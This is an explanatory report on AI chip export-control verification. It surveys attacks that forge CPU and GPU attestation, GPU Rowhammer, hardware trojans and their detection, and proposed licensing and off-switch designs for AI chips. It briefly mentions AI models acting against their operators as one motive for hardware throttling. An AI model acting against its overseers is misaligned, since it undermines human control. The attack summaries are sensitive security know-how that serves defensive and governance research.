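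The keys were valuable because they came from machines that were still trusted. WireTap's researchers took theirs from a machine in fully trusted status, according to SecurityWeek, and TEE.fail's researchers did the same on newer hardware. With Intel's certifying key, Chuang and colleagues could approve their own attestation keys and sign reports for software running without any protection. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says they forged a quote (a signed attestation report) with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

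TEE.fail also broke the link between the Intel and Nvidia attestation reports in a server with an Nvidia accelerator. Without needing a key from an Nvidia GPU, the researchers presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and a forged Intel quote made the rest of the system look sound. Two applications, one for hosting programmers' notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran unprotected, and a customer would have seen valid signatures from both companies.

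Fixing attestation alone would not have protected every system attacked. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, shares one master key among all the machines that process its transactions. Chuang and colleagues read a machine's private key from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, without using Intel's attestation keys. Their AMD result was similar. Zen 5 processors hide encrypted memory from the operator's software, but someone monitoring the wires between the processor and memory can still see it.

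### The vendors' answers

Both companies replied that they do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and says that the company's earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope still stands. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

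Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory-encryption hardware, so existing processors will probably stay vulnerable until they are retired. WireTap suggests ways to make the attack harder, such as using faster memory connections and encrypting the signature in the quote. The most thorough remedy is non-deterministic encryption, but this would need new hardware, and Chuang and colleagues say that using it at server scale needs further research.

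Vendors sometimes fix attacks that they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released a firmware fix for a different physical attack, which could have let someone run their own code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the fix an extra layer of defence and repeats that the attack falls outside the threat model.

Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects that use confidential computing have responded by checking where processors are. They now verify that a processor is in a known cloud company's data centre, or accept only listed processors in places they trust. This remedy is nearly circular for an export authority, which often hopes to use attestation to help establish a chip's location.

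### Software attacks in 2026

The most important later attack uses only software, with no interposer. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, by Muyan Shen and Yu Qin, described how an operator could extract the secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. They tested it on an EPYC 7413. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite the flash memory that holds its firmware, and an operator can do both.

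AMD had designed the system so that old, flawed firmware could not imitate new firmware. Each processor has a secret root seed, and its boot ROM hashes that seed repeatedly. For one layer of firmware, with versions numbered from 0 to 255, the chain is

s(255) = root seed, and s(v − 1) = Hash(s(v)).

Firmware of version v receives a value derived from s(v). The values for older versions are easy to calculate from s(v), but calculating those for newer versions would require reversing the hash. An intruder who breaks into version 10 should therefore be unable to sign as version 11. But anyone who obtains the root seed can calculate the whole chain and forge a report for any version, including those AMD has not yet released.

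Shen and Qin obtained the root seed in two stages. They first got an old version of the firmware to run their code, then exploited missing protection on the chip's fuses. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that the company dealt with the first stage in 2021 and that it is impossible on later firmware. When the pair reported the second stage in April 2026, AMD answered that no action was necessary because the second stage depended on the first.

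AMD is right that up-to-date firmware blocks the first stage of the attack, but a verifier can't rely on that, because it learns which firmware is running from reports that the seed can forge. The operator chooses which firmware to load, and on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, the boot ROM can't block old versions. An operator could load firmware from 2021, extract the seed and then forge reports for the newest release. The demonstration covers only Milan and doesn't show that later processors share the fault.

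AMD treated Fabricked, another 2026 attack, as an ordinary flaw. A missing check in the security processor's firmware let an administrator redirect some of the processor's internal traffic on certain Zen 5 products, which could compromise the integrity of a protected virtual machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the flaw a severity score of 5.9 and lists firmware fixes that AMD has released or plans to release. Both attacks use only software, so they fall within the normal threat model.

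### Bit flips in graphics memory

Other attacks on GPUs require no physical access to the server. Repeatedly accessing some memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attack flipped bits in every memory bank tested, despite the memory's built-in defences. It ran as a program with an ordinary user's rights and needed no special equipment.

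The attacker must share the GPU with the victim, as customers of some cloud services do. In the team's demonstration, flipped bits ruined the accuracy of another user's AI models, which had been 80%. According to the University of Toronto, a single flip in the exponent of one of a model's weights could be enough to do this, because it changes the weight's value enormously.

Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, The Hacker News (2025) reported. That setting uses some of the card's memory, slows it and isn't available on every model, according to Tom's Hardware.

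Three studies in 2026 went further by corrupting the tables that control which memory a program may use. GDDRHammer and GeForge gave an attacker access to GPU memory belonging to others. Researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000.

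GPUBreach, the third, took over the whole server from an RTX A6000. It worked even with the IOMMU switched on. This unit limits which parts of the server's memory a device can reach, and it stops GeForge from taking over the server. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPUBreach also leaked secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library. Nvidia said it might update its advice. Google paid a $600 reward, which heise online's *GPUBreach* takes as a sign that Google doesn't consider the danger great, since serious flaws in Chrome can earn $43,000.

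None of these studies forged an Nvidia attestation, and the keys that GPUBreach leaked belonged to a program, not to the GPU's own root of trust. The published bit flips are also in GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 uses HBM. The experiments are still a reason not to read too much into a valid report, because corrupting a model an hour after startup does not change the GPU's firmware measurements.

### When the owner is the adversary

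In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes three roles in confidential computing: the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it and the customer whose data it processes. The usual threat model assumes that the operator's software may be hostile but that the operator keeps outsiders from physically tampering with the chip.

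Excluding physical attacks is mostly sensible for a cloud customer, and it keeps the hardware affordable. A hospital, for example, worries about a dishonest administrator or a hacked host. It has little reason to fear that a large cloud company will fit interposers to its own servers, because the company would be risking its whole business for one customer's records.

A government checking an unwilling owner is in a different position, because the owner controls the building and can try again after a failed attack. In 2019, Lee and colleagues named end users attacking their own machines as one of two likely kinds of attacker, and gave licences as an example of what such users might want. The vendors' statements therefore shouldn't reassure an export authority, because Intel and AMD never promised to resist attacks by the owner, who is the attacker it worries about most.

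Blockchain networks are the closest civilian parallel. Many let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation, so operators are strangers who may profit from cheating. The forum post quotes an earlier paper's recommendation that such networks stop accepting arbitrary newcomers' machines as trusted. If a government followed the same advice, it would export only to buyers it already trusted and would need attestation much less.

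### From one key to thousands

Defenders of attestation reasonably reply that a smuggler or treaty violator would have to cheat on thousands of chips, whereas the laboratories each needed to succeed only a few times. In their proposal for a sealed security processor, Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that it is enough for verification if nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Random inspection is effective at that scale. If an owner had visibly tampered with 5% of the servers in a large fleet, inspecting 60 at random would find at least one tampered server about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

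After copying a key, an owner could remove the interposer, and an inspector who came later might find an ordinary server. The argument therefore depends on seals or enclosures that show when somebody has opened a machine, which ordinary servers lack.

Little has been published on the cost per machine, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it is prohibitive. The equipment is cheap and reusable. WireTap's extraction took up to 45 minutes, and TEE.fail's takes about 15, according to the forum post. An owner with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, would need one processor key from each of 1,250 servers. At 45 minutes each, that is about 940 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work for one person. At 15 minutes each, it is about two months. These figures assume that every attempt works, and they probably leave out the time to open each server and fit the interposer. Nobody has published a trial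 on a whole fleet. The true cost could be several times higher and still be small compared with the price of the GPUs.

The owner might not need 1,250 keys. If a verifier accepts any genuine Intel key, one stolen key can sign reports for many machines. A verifier can prevent this by recording which key belongs to which server and checking whether any key signs reports for several servers. The owner would then have to extract a key from every server that was supposed to report. The manufacturer can also revoke a key once somebody notices the misuse.

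Shen and Qin's attack could weaken the argument from scale much more than the interposers do. It requires no soldering, although an owner would still have to repeat it on every machine because each Milan processor has its own seed. The researchers rewrote the firmware through the board's management processor, so an owner might be able to automate much of the work remotely, but they did not test this.

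All these estimates concern CPU keys. Stealing those would defeat a check that relies on software in a confidential virtual machine, such as a record of a model's training. It would not defeat a check that requires each GPU to respond with its own identity key, and none of these studies reports extracting that key from a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. There is no obvious place to insert an interposer, because the GPU's memory is inside the same package as its processor. Gu and colleagues write that opening the package to probe it is likely to destroy the chip. That would make each attempt expensive, but they give no success rate or price, so the cost of copying a thousand GPU identities is unknown.

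## Experiments in finding hidden functions in chips

Opening a GPU's package would probably destroy the chip, but a buyer looking for a backdoor could accept losing a few chips to find out if thousands of others have one. Whether opening the chips could reveal this depends on where the backdoor is.

### Circuit, firmware and keys

A hidden off-switch could be part of the chip's circuits, for example a few gates that freeze the chip when a certain pattern of data arrives. It could also be an undocumented command in the firmware of a management processor. Or whoever holds the signing keys could write it later and send it out as an update, in which case the chip would contain nothing to find before then.

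Finding no hidden function in one part of a system reveals little about the other parts. Images of a circuit don't show what the firmware does, and the firmware changes with every update. Reading all the firmware wouldn't expose a trojan in the processor that runs it, because the code itself would be correct. Neither examination shows who has a copy of the signing key or what they will sign next year. To learn that, a buyer would have to inspect the vendor's staff and procedures.

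### Trojans designed to escape detection

Inspectors who photograph a chip can reliably see its metal wiring and the outlines of its transistors. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, designed a trojan that changes neither. Chip factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each region conducts. A factory could make a gate always output 1 by using the wrong type of dopant in parts of it.

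Becker and colleagues applied the idea to the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a 128-bit counter c with a 128-bit key k, both normally random. The trojan fixes every bit of k and all but n bits of c, so the output depends on only n random bits. With n = 32 there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an attacker who knows the fixed bits to try them all. The output still passed NIST's tests for randomness, because encryption makes even a predictable input look random. The trojan could also pass the generator's built-in self-test, which only compares a checksum for one fixed input with the expected value. At the time, Becker and colleagues knew of no hardware trojan outside academic research.

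Other researchers later found that stripping away more of the chip reveals such changes, at an estimated 16 times the cost of stopping at the metal wiring. That estimate appears in a paper by Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), *A2*, who went further and had a trojan manufactured. They added a tiny analogue circuit to an open-source processor, the OR1200. Each time a chosen wire changes value, the circuit moves a little charge into a capacitor, which slowly leaks. If V is the capacitor's voltage, V₀ the supply voltage, and a and b the sizes of the small collecting capacitor and the main one, each change of the wire adds

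ΔV = a(V₀ − V) / (a + b).

In normal use, the wire rarely changes and the charge leaks away. When it changes many times rapidly, the voltage crosses a threshold and the circuit flips the bit that records whether a program has full control of the processor. The chosen wire signals a division by zero, so an ordinary program could set off the trojan by repeatedly dividing by zero. In measurements at various speeds, the triggers fired after an average of 7 to 14 changes.

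The trojan worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and five ordinary programs did not trigger it. It took up less than 0.08% of a 2.1 mm² chip, and its trigger can be as small as a single added gate. Yang and colleagues thought that power measurements and visual inspection were unlikely to find one gate among 100,000, and recommended monitoring the chip's behaviour while it runs.

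An attacker could connect the same kind of trigger to a circuit that halts the chip. The command would then arrive inside an ordinary computing job, so a firewall would have no basis for blocking it. The attacker would still need to get a program onto the machine, which is easy at a company that rents out GPUs but much harder in a closed government laboratory.

### Comparing a chip with its design files

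The largest public test of detection by imaging is a 2023 trial by Endres Puschner and colleagues, who used chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations (smaller numbers are newer). They couldn't tamper with finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them, altered the design files. The files then differed from the chips in 40 places, much as they would if a factory had tampered with the chips.

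The searchers did not know what he had changed or where. They ground the chips down, took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare every standard cell (a ready-made block of transistors that performs a simple logical operation) with the files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of the 40 changes and had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The three changes they missed were all on the 28 nm chip.

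Of the 40 changes, 24 swapped one standard cell for another. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) searched the same images again for those swaps by comparing the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections in a chip.

| Generation | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
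| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 swaps, but Dorschel and colleagues also found swaps that it would miss. Some cells with opposite functions have the same pattern of vias. For example, an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. One such pair in the 90 nm cell library was practically indistinguishable, and the 28 nm library had five pairs with matching patterns. Sharper images of the same kind wouldn't distinguish such cells, although a more expensive technique that shows dopants might.

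To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, they laid out a small open-source processor called Ibex and swapped two cells in the 28 nm version and three in the 65 nm version. In simulation, either change gave every program the highest privileges. They never manufactured the altered designs. A trojan this crude would also be noticed as soon as an ordinary program accessed something it shouldn't, and one with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps.

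Leaving the nine cell types in those five pairs out of the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013%. Only the designer can apply this defence, and only before manufacture, so it doesn't help someone who has already bought the GPU.

Both studies looked for changes made after the chip was designed and assumed that the designer was honest. If Nvidia had designed an off-switch into the H20, even a perfect comparison of the chip with its design files would find no discrepancy, because the off-switch would be in both. The method can therefore help Nvidia check its factory, but it can't resolve the Chinese regulator's suspicion of Nvidia. A buyer also wouldn't normally have the design files.

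### From a test chip to an accelerator

An H100 has about 80 billion transistors on an 814 mm² die. If a standard cell contains ten transistors on average, the H100 has about 8 billion cells, and the four chips in the 2023 trial had about 15 million transistors in total, less than 1/5,000 of the H100's count. At the trial's false-alarm rate, checking an H100 would produce about 2.7 million false alarms. Reviewing each for one minute would take one person about 22 years of full-time work. This estimate is probably too high, since much of a GPU is repetitive memory that software can check more easily. But the H100 is made on a much newer process than 28 nm, and Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink.

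Taking the pictures is slow too. At one nanometre and two millionths of a second per pixel, a single electron beam would need about 51 years to scan one layer of an H100. Ninety beams in parallel would need about seven months. Multi-beam microscopes already exist, and DiBattista (2025), a vice president at the chip-processing company Varioscale, has published images from one that show remnants of transistor gates in a modern chip. A determined government could probably afford to scan one layer, but it would then have to work out what the circuits do. *Design for Assurance*, a 2023 paper on detecting trojans, says that reverse-engineering a chip with billions of transistors could take years.

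Examining a chip this way destroys it, and how much a buyer can learn about other chips from it depends on how the trojan was inserted. A change to the masks, the stencils that print the circuit, would be in every chip made with them, so examining one chip could be enough to find it. If someone had altered one chip in every thousand, a buyer who destroyed ten would have about a 1% chance of picking an altered one.

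X-ray imaging can in principle leave the chip intact. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes imaging a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. But the sample was less than five thousandths of a millimetre across, and the team had to cut it out of the chip. Members of the same team write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. In June 2026, another synchrotron team reported a resolution finer than 8 nanometres in *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections*, but on a gold test pattern, not a chip.

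Equipment that fits in a laboratory is much further behind. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray*, imaged a patch of a 130 nm chip measuring about 25 by 10 micrometres. The scan took just over ten hours, compared with about 240 with their previous detector, and they estimate that two hours would have been enough. At that speed, imaging the area of an H100 would still take more than 700 years. They also had to thin the chip first, and their resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres is too coarse to show the transistors in a current accelerator.

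The packaging is hard to inspect as well. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use CoWoS, a packaging method that mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) reports that X-ray inspection can't adequately resolve the fine wiring layers in that base. Transistors are far smaller than that wiring.

Searching one small area is more realistic on a limited budget. An inspector could, for example, image only the GPU's security processor and skip the thousands of identical arithmetic units. But this would miss an off-switch elsewhere, such as in the circuits that distribute power or the clock signal.

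### Open security hardware

Makers could publish the design of the security processor so that buyers don't have to reconstruct it from images. OpenTitan and Caliptra, the two open root-of-trust projects, publish the source code that describes their circuits, along with boot code, other firmware and tests. Anyone can search the published code for undocumented commands, and a third expert can check it when two disagree about what a function does.

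Google helped found OpenTitan, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes chips based on it. Caliptra is a block that chipmakers can build into their own processors. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use neither design as their root of trust, so buyers can't yet inspect the root of trust in these GPUs in this way.

Publishing a design makes it riskier for the designer to include a backdoor, but only if people read the design and act on what they find. Juniper, for example, adopted the Dual EC random number generator a year after outside researchers had shown how its constants could hide a backdoor.

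A buyer of a chip with an open root of trust must still trust that the factory built the published design. The maker must turn the logic described in the source code into a physical layout using the factory's cells, and adds memory, fuses and analogue circuits that may not be public. Dorschel and colleagues hid their trojan in Ibex, which is also the processor in OpenTitan, and their trojan would not change the published source code.

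Openness also makes some attacks easier. Yang and colleagues note that a public specification helps an attacker at the factory find the right wires. However, a skilled attacker could work out much of this information from the layout, and a buyer who mainly distrusts the designer still benefits from being able to read the design.

The larger limitation is that the root of trust covers so little of the chip. If Nvidia signed firmware containing an off-switch, an uncompromised Caliptra block would still start it.

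### What would settle a claim of remote shutdown

Nvidia could plausibly add an off-switch through a firmware update, but the H20 dispute is about whether the chip already has one. Four kinds of evidence could help answer that question.

| Evidence | What would confirm an off-switch | What it could rule out | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware analysis | A command that stops the chip, repeated by another laboratory | Such a command in the version examined | Trojans in the circuit, and later firmware |
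| Network observation | A recorded message that stops the chip each time someone replays it | A need for frequent online authorisation | A command that nobody sent during the test |
| Imaging of samples | A circuit that can halt the chip, and a working trigger for it | Most crude changes made at the factory, given the design files | Look-alike cells, and anything in the original design |
| Disclosure of the design | A stop function in the files | An openly written stop function | Differences between the files and the product |

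A laboratory could, at little cost, run an H20 for a year with no outside connection. If the chip kept working, it would not depend on a licence that must be renewed online at least once a year. It could still respond to a stop command or to a trigger hidden in a computing job, or contain a lock set for a later date, like some of those in the Polish trains.

Firmware analysis would be much stronger if Nvidia shared its source code. Reviewers could read the code, compile it themselves, and compare the hash of the result with the measurement in the GPU's attestation report. A match would be evidence that the chip runs the code they had read. However, the measurement comes from Nvidia's hardware, so a buyer who suspects Nvidia of planting a trojan there can't fully trust it.

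The regulator could prove its claim with a single demonstration, if its engineers have a working command and are willing to stop an H20 in front of independent witnesses. Without such a demonstration, the suspicion can remain after any number of failed searches, because the searchers might have looked in the wrong place each time.

Nvidia can't prove its denial of hidden functions by testing, because no test can rule out every possible trigger. Opening its firmware to reviewers would make the denial much more credible, but could expose trade secrets and exploitable bugs. Even then, a chip could contain functions Nvidia doesn't know about. A factory insider could have altered the chip, or a function could have been included by mistake, as may have happened with an undocumented function in several generations of Apple's processors.

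Narrower claims are easier to test. For instance, Nvidia could state that a specific firmware version contains no command that halts the GPU without the operator's credentials, and let an outside laboratory check the source code. Each new version would need its own check.

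## Designs for usage licences and off-switches

Engineers have published several designs for an AI chip that stops or slows down unless somebody keeps authorising it, but none has become a product. In his April 2026 survey, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

Most of the designs use an expiring licence because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, an owner could block a command to stop.

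### RAND's two proposals

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a scheme called offline licensing. The H100 already counts its operations, its memory accesses and its traffic with other chips. According to Ansari, the main addition would be logic that compares those counts with a maximum set by the licence. When the licence expired, the GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

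The RAND team compared this to Intel On Demand, which unlocks features in processors already sold. That product is decent evidence that a maker can license part of a chip after sale, but Intel did not have to design it to withstand tampering in a foreign government's laboratory. Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest basis for a licence but also the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

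RAND's other proposal, fixed-set networking, would let a GPU exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of chips, and much more slowly with any others. A related idea from a US Commerce Department request for comments would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending one copy at that speed would take at least 140 seconds. Chips that had to exchange that much after every training step would spend most of their time waiting for data.

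Newer training methods exchange data far less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers synchronised their machines once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 140-second transfer would take up about 6% of the time. He rates networking limits built into chips as speculative, and found no analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training but allow ordinary scientific computing. Fixed-set networking gives an authority less power over the owner than a licence does, because a chip outside its group still works.

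Also in January 2024, the Center for a New American Security in Washington proposed putting a hardened security module in all high-performance data-centre AI chips (CNAS, 2024). The module could apply different rules as policy changed. The center suggested that where inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks.

### A licence that firmware checks

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version of offline licensing that a firmware update might add to chips already in use. The chip would need to verify its maker's signature on firmware, block old firmware versions, and have some permanent memory that the owner can't easily rewrite. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has all three, but Petrie could not tell how much of that memory is free.

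Suppose a regulator wants to let one GPU perform 10¹⁵ operations per second for 30 days. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the allowance is

10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations.

The licence is a small file, and the GPU checks each part of it:

| Part of the licence | Example | What the GPU checks | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | GPU 48213 | It matches the GPU's own number | Using one licence on thousands of GPUs |
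| Counter | 17 | It is higher than the last one used, 16 | Using a licence twice |
| Allowance | 2.6 × 10²¹ operations | It is a reasonable number | Errors such as a negative allowance |
| Expiry | 30 days after issue | The date has not passed | Saving licences for later |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above | It is valid under the regulator's public key | Forging or editing a licence |

The GPU runs these checks after its normal secure startup. If any check fails, it requests another licence and does not compute. If they all pass, it records licence 17 as used before adding the allowance to its meter, so the owner can't collect the allowance and then stop the GPU from recording the licence as used. The meter counts down as the GPU works, and at zero the GPU halts and checks for licence 18.

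Unlike this example, Petrie's own licence counts clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time in use. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days at the 1.41 gigahertz of Nvidia's older A100. An allowance in operations lasts longer if the chip is partly idle. At 40% of full speed, the 30-day allowance above would last 75 days. Clock cycles therefore suit an export regulator who wants regular renewals, while operations suit a treaty that limits training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set quotas of operations.

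Petrie's licence also has no expiry date, so an owner could save unused licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. He suggests requiring an attestation that the old licences have been used up before issuing more. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, includes both a budget and an expiry date in a licence that the chip checks without network contact. To enforce the date offline, the chip needs a clock that the owner can't reset and that keeps running when the power is off.

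The size of the permanent memory could also limit how many times owners can renew a licence. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each 30-day licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last about eight years. But in his design the GPU loses the unused part of a licence when it powers off, so a GPU that restarted every week would use up 100 licences in under two years. A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a new random number at every start and wait for a signed reply.

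In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. He thought the design would probably be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, but he did not build it. He conceded that physical attacks could defeat it and relied on them being expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. For instance, an owner might tamper with the wires that carry the usage count, and he suggested comparing several meters to detect this. A single flawed firmware release could also give attackers lasting access, because chips that had not been updated past it could keep running it.

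A licence could also cover one job instead of a month's use, though this could be far more intrusive than counting clock cycles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates per-job licensing as moderately feasible within two to five years, but warns that the authority might need substantial access to the owner's algorithms to judge each job.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

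An owner who gets past a single firmware check can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the circuits. Each of these "security blocks" controls a small function the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. If a block has no authorisation, its function stops and the chip's results are wrong.

Each block goes through the same steps:

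1. At power-on, its allowance is zero.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up. It then falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block halts the function it controls.

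An old licence is useless because the block uses a new random number each time. The block also contains no secret key to steal, since it needs only the public key to check a signature.

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of the block, about 9,000 logic gates or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this transistor count leaves little room for protection against voltage disturbances and attacks that measure power use. Even if the blocks tripled in size, they would take up only about 1.5% of the chip, so area alone is unlikely to make the design impractical. Petrie acknowledges that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout. He suggests placing them where there is slack in signal timing, but gives no measurement of the effect on speed.

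The claimed resistance to attack comes from repeating the block 10,000 times. Suppose an attacker editing a finished circuit with a focused ion beam can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. The chance of disabling all 10,000 without damaging the chip would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If disabling 5,000 were enough to make the chip usable, the chance would rise to about 1 in 150, though the attacker would still have to make thousands of delicate edits to each chip.

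This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. A mistake in their common design or a stolen signing key could open all of them at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing blocks that use different kinds of cryptography. One variant uses no cryptography and accepts a licence only if it contains the right 50 bits out of 10,000 secret ones.

Building the public key into the circuit prevents anyone from changing it after manufacture, but it also prevents a regulator from replacing it if the matching private key is stolen. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. If the key is part of the printed circuit, each new key would require changing at least one of the masks used in manufacture.

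Petrie describes the design but reports no prototype or simulation. It would take years to reach most data centres, because chipmakers would have to design new chips and owners would have to replace their old ones.

### Slowing instead of stopping

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) proposed a way to slow AI work by degrees instead of shutting down the whole chip, which would also stop harmless work. They were worried about AI models that act against their operators' wishes as well as about malicious people.

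The four controls restrict the GPU's memory system. Three act on its L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares, and one acts on the smaller memory inside each core. A language model first reads the prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece, and the controls affect these two phases differently. The table shows how much speed is lost when each control cuts its resource to one-eighth or makes the delay eight times longer. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

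| Control | What it does | Loss when reading | Loss when writing | Flip-flops added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Stops new data from using part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | Holds up each request to the cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache response rate | Limits how often the cache can reply | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Core memory access | Lets fewer memory banks respond at once | 63% | 17% | None |

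Ma and Forzani tested the controls in a detailed simulation of an A100. Each control can switch levels in a single clock cycle. With the three that mainly affect reading, the simulated GPU took 5,000 to 80,000 cycles to settle at its new speed. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds (the paper's figure of about 50 milliseconds appears to be an error).

Ordinary programs slowed much less. Of six programs for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics, only one slowed heavily, and only under the control on core memory. Switching off some of the GPU's cores, however, slowed nearly everything. The language-model results apply only to running models, because Ma and Forzani did not simulate training.

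Slowing chips by 80% might give people time to investigate a misbehaving model, but it leaves each chip with a fifth of its speed, so a government with five times as many chips as it needed could carry on as before. The controls could respond to a signed message from an outside authority, but Ma and Forzani recognise that an adversary may try to block it. To work against an unwilling owner, the controls would therefore probably have to take effect when a licence expired. The study assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, so it provides no evidence on whether the controls would resist physical tampering.

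### One signer or five

Any licensing system can fail in two opposite ways. One is wrongful authorisation, in which a chip gets a licence it shouldn't have, perhaps because a thief has stolen the signing key. The other is wrongful shutdown, in which a chip that should be running can't get a licence, perhaps because the issuer's servers have failed or a government refuses to sign. Preventing one can make the other more likely. For example, Petrie recommends backup copies of the key because chips would stop permanently if every copy were destroyed, but each backup gives a thief another copy to steal.

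A threshold signature can make both failures less likely. Suppose five organisations each hold a share of the signing key, and any three can sign a licence together. Nobody needs to assemble the complete key, and the chip can check the result like any other signature.

Suppose that over a year each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A wrongful authorisation then requires at least three compromised holders, and its probability is

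10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

If each holder also has an independent 5% chance of being unable to sign, the probability of a wrongful shutdown is the same, because three holders would have to be out of action. A single signer would have a 5% chance of each failure. Other thresholds reduce one risk at the expense of the other:

| Holders who must sign | Wrongful authorisation | Wrongful shutdown |
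|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests requiring signatures from every government in a set or from a majority of them. Requiring every signature is meant to restrain the use of an off-switch, but it would let any one government shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

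The figure of 0.12% also depends on the holders failing independently, which is hard to arrange. If all five used the same signing software, and there were a 1% chance of a flaw that compromised them all, the risk of wrongful authorisation would rise to about 1.1%, more than nine times as high. Legal pressure could raise the risk further. Suppose three of the holders are in one country, and there is a 5% chance that its government orders them all to sign or all to refuse. The threshold then gives no protection against that government, and the risk is back to at least 5%.

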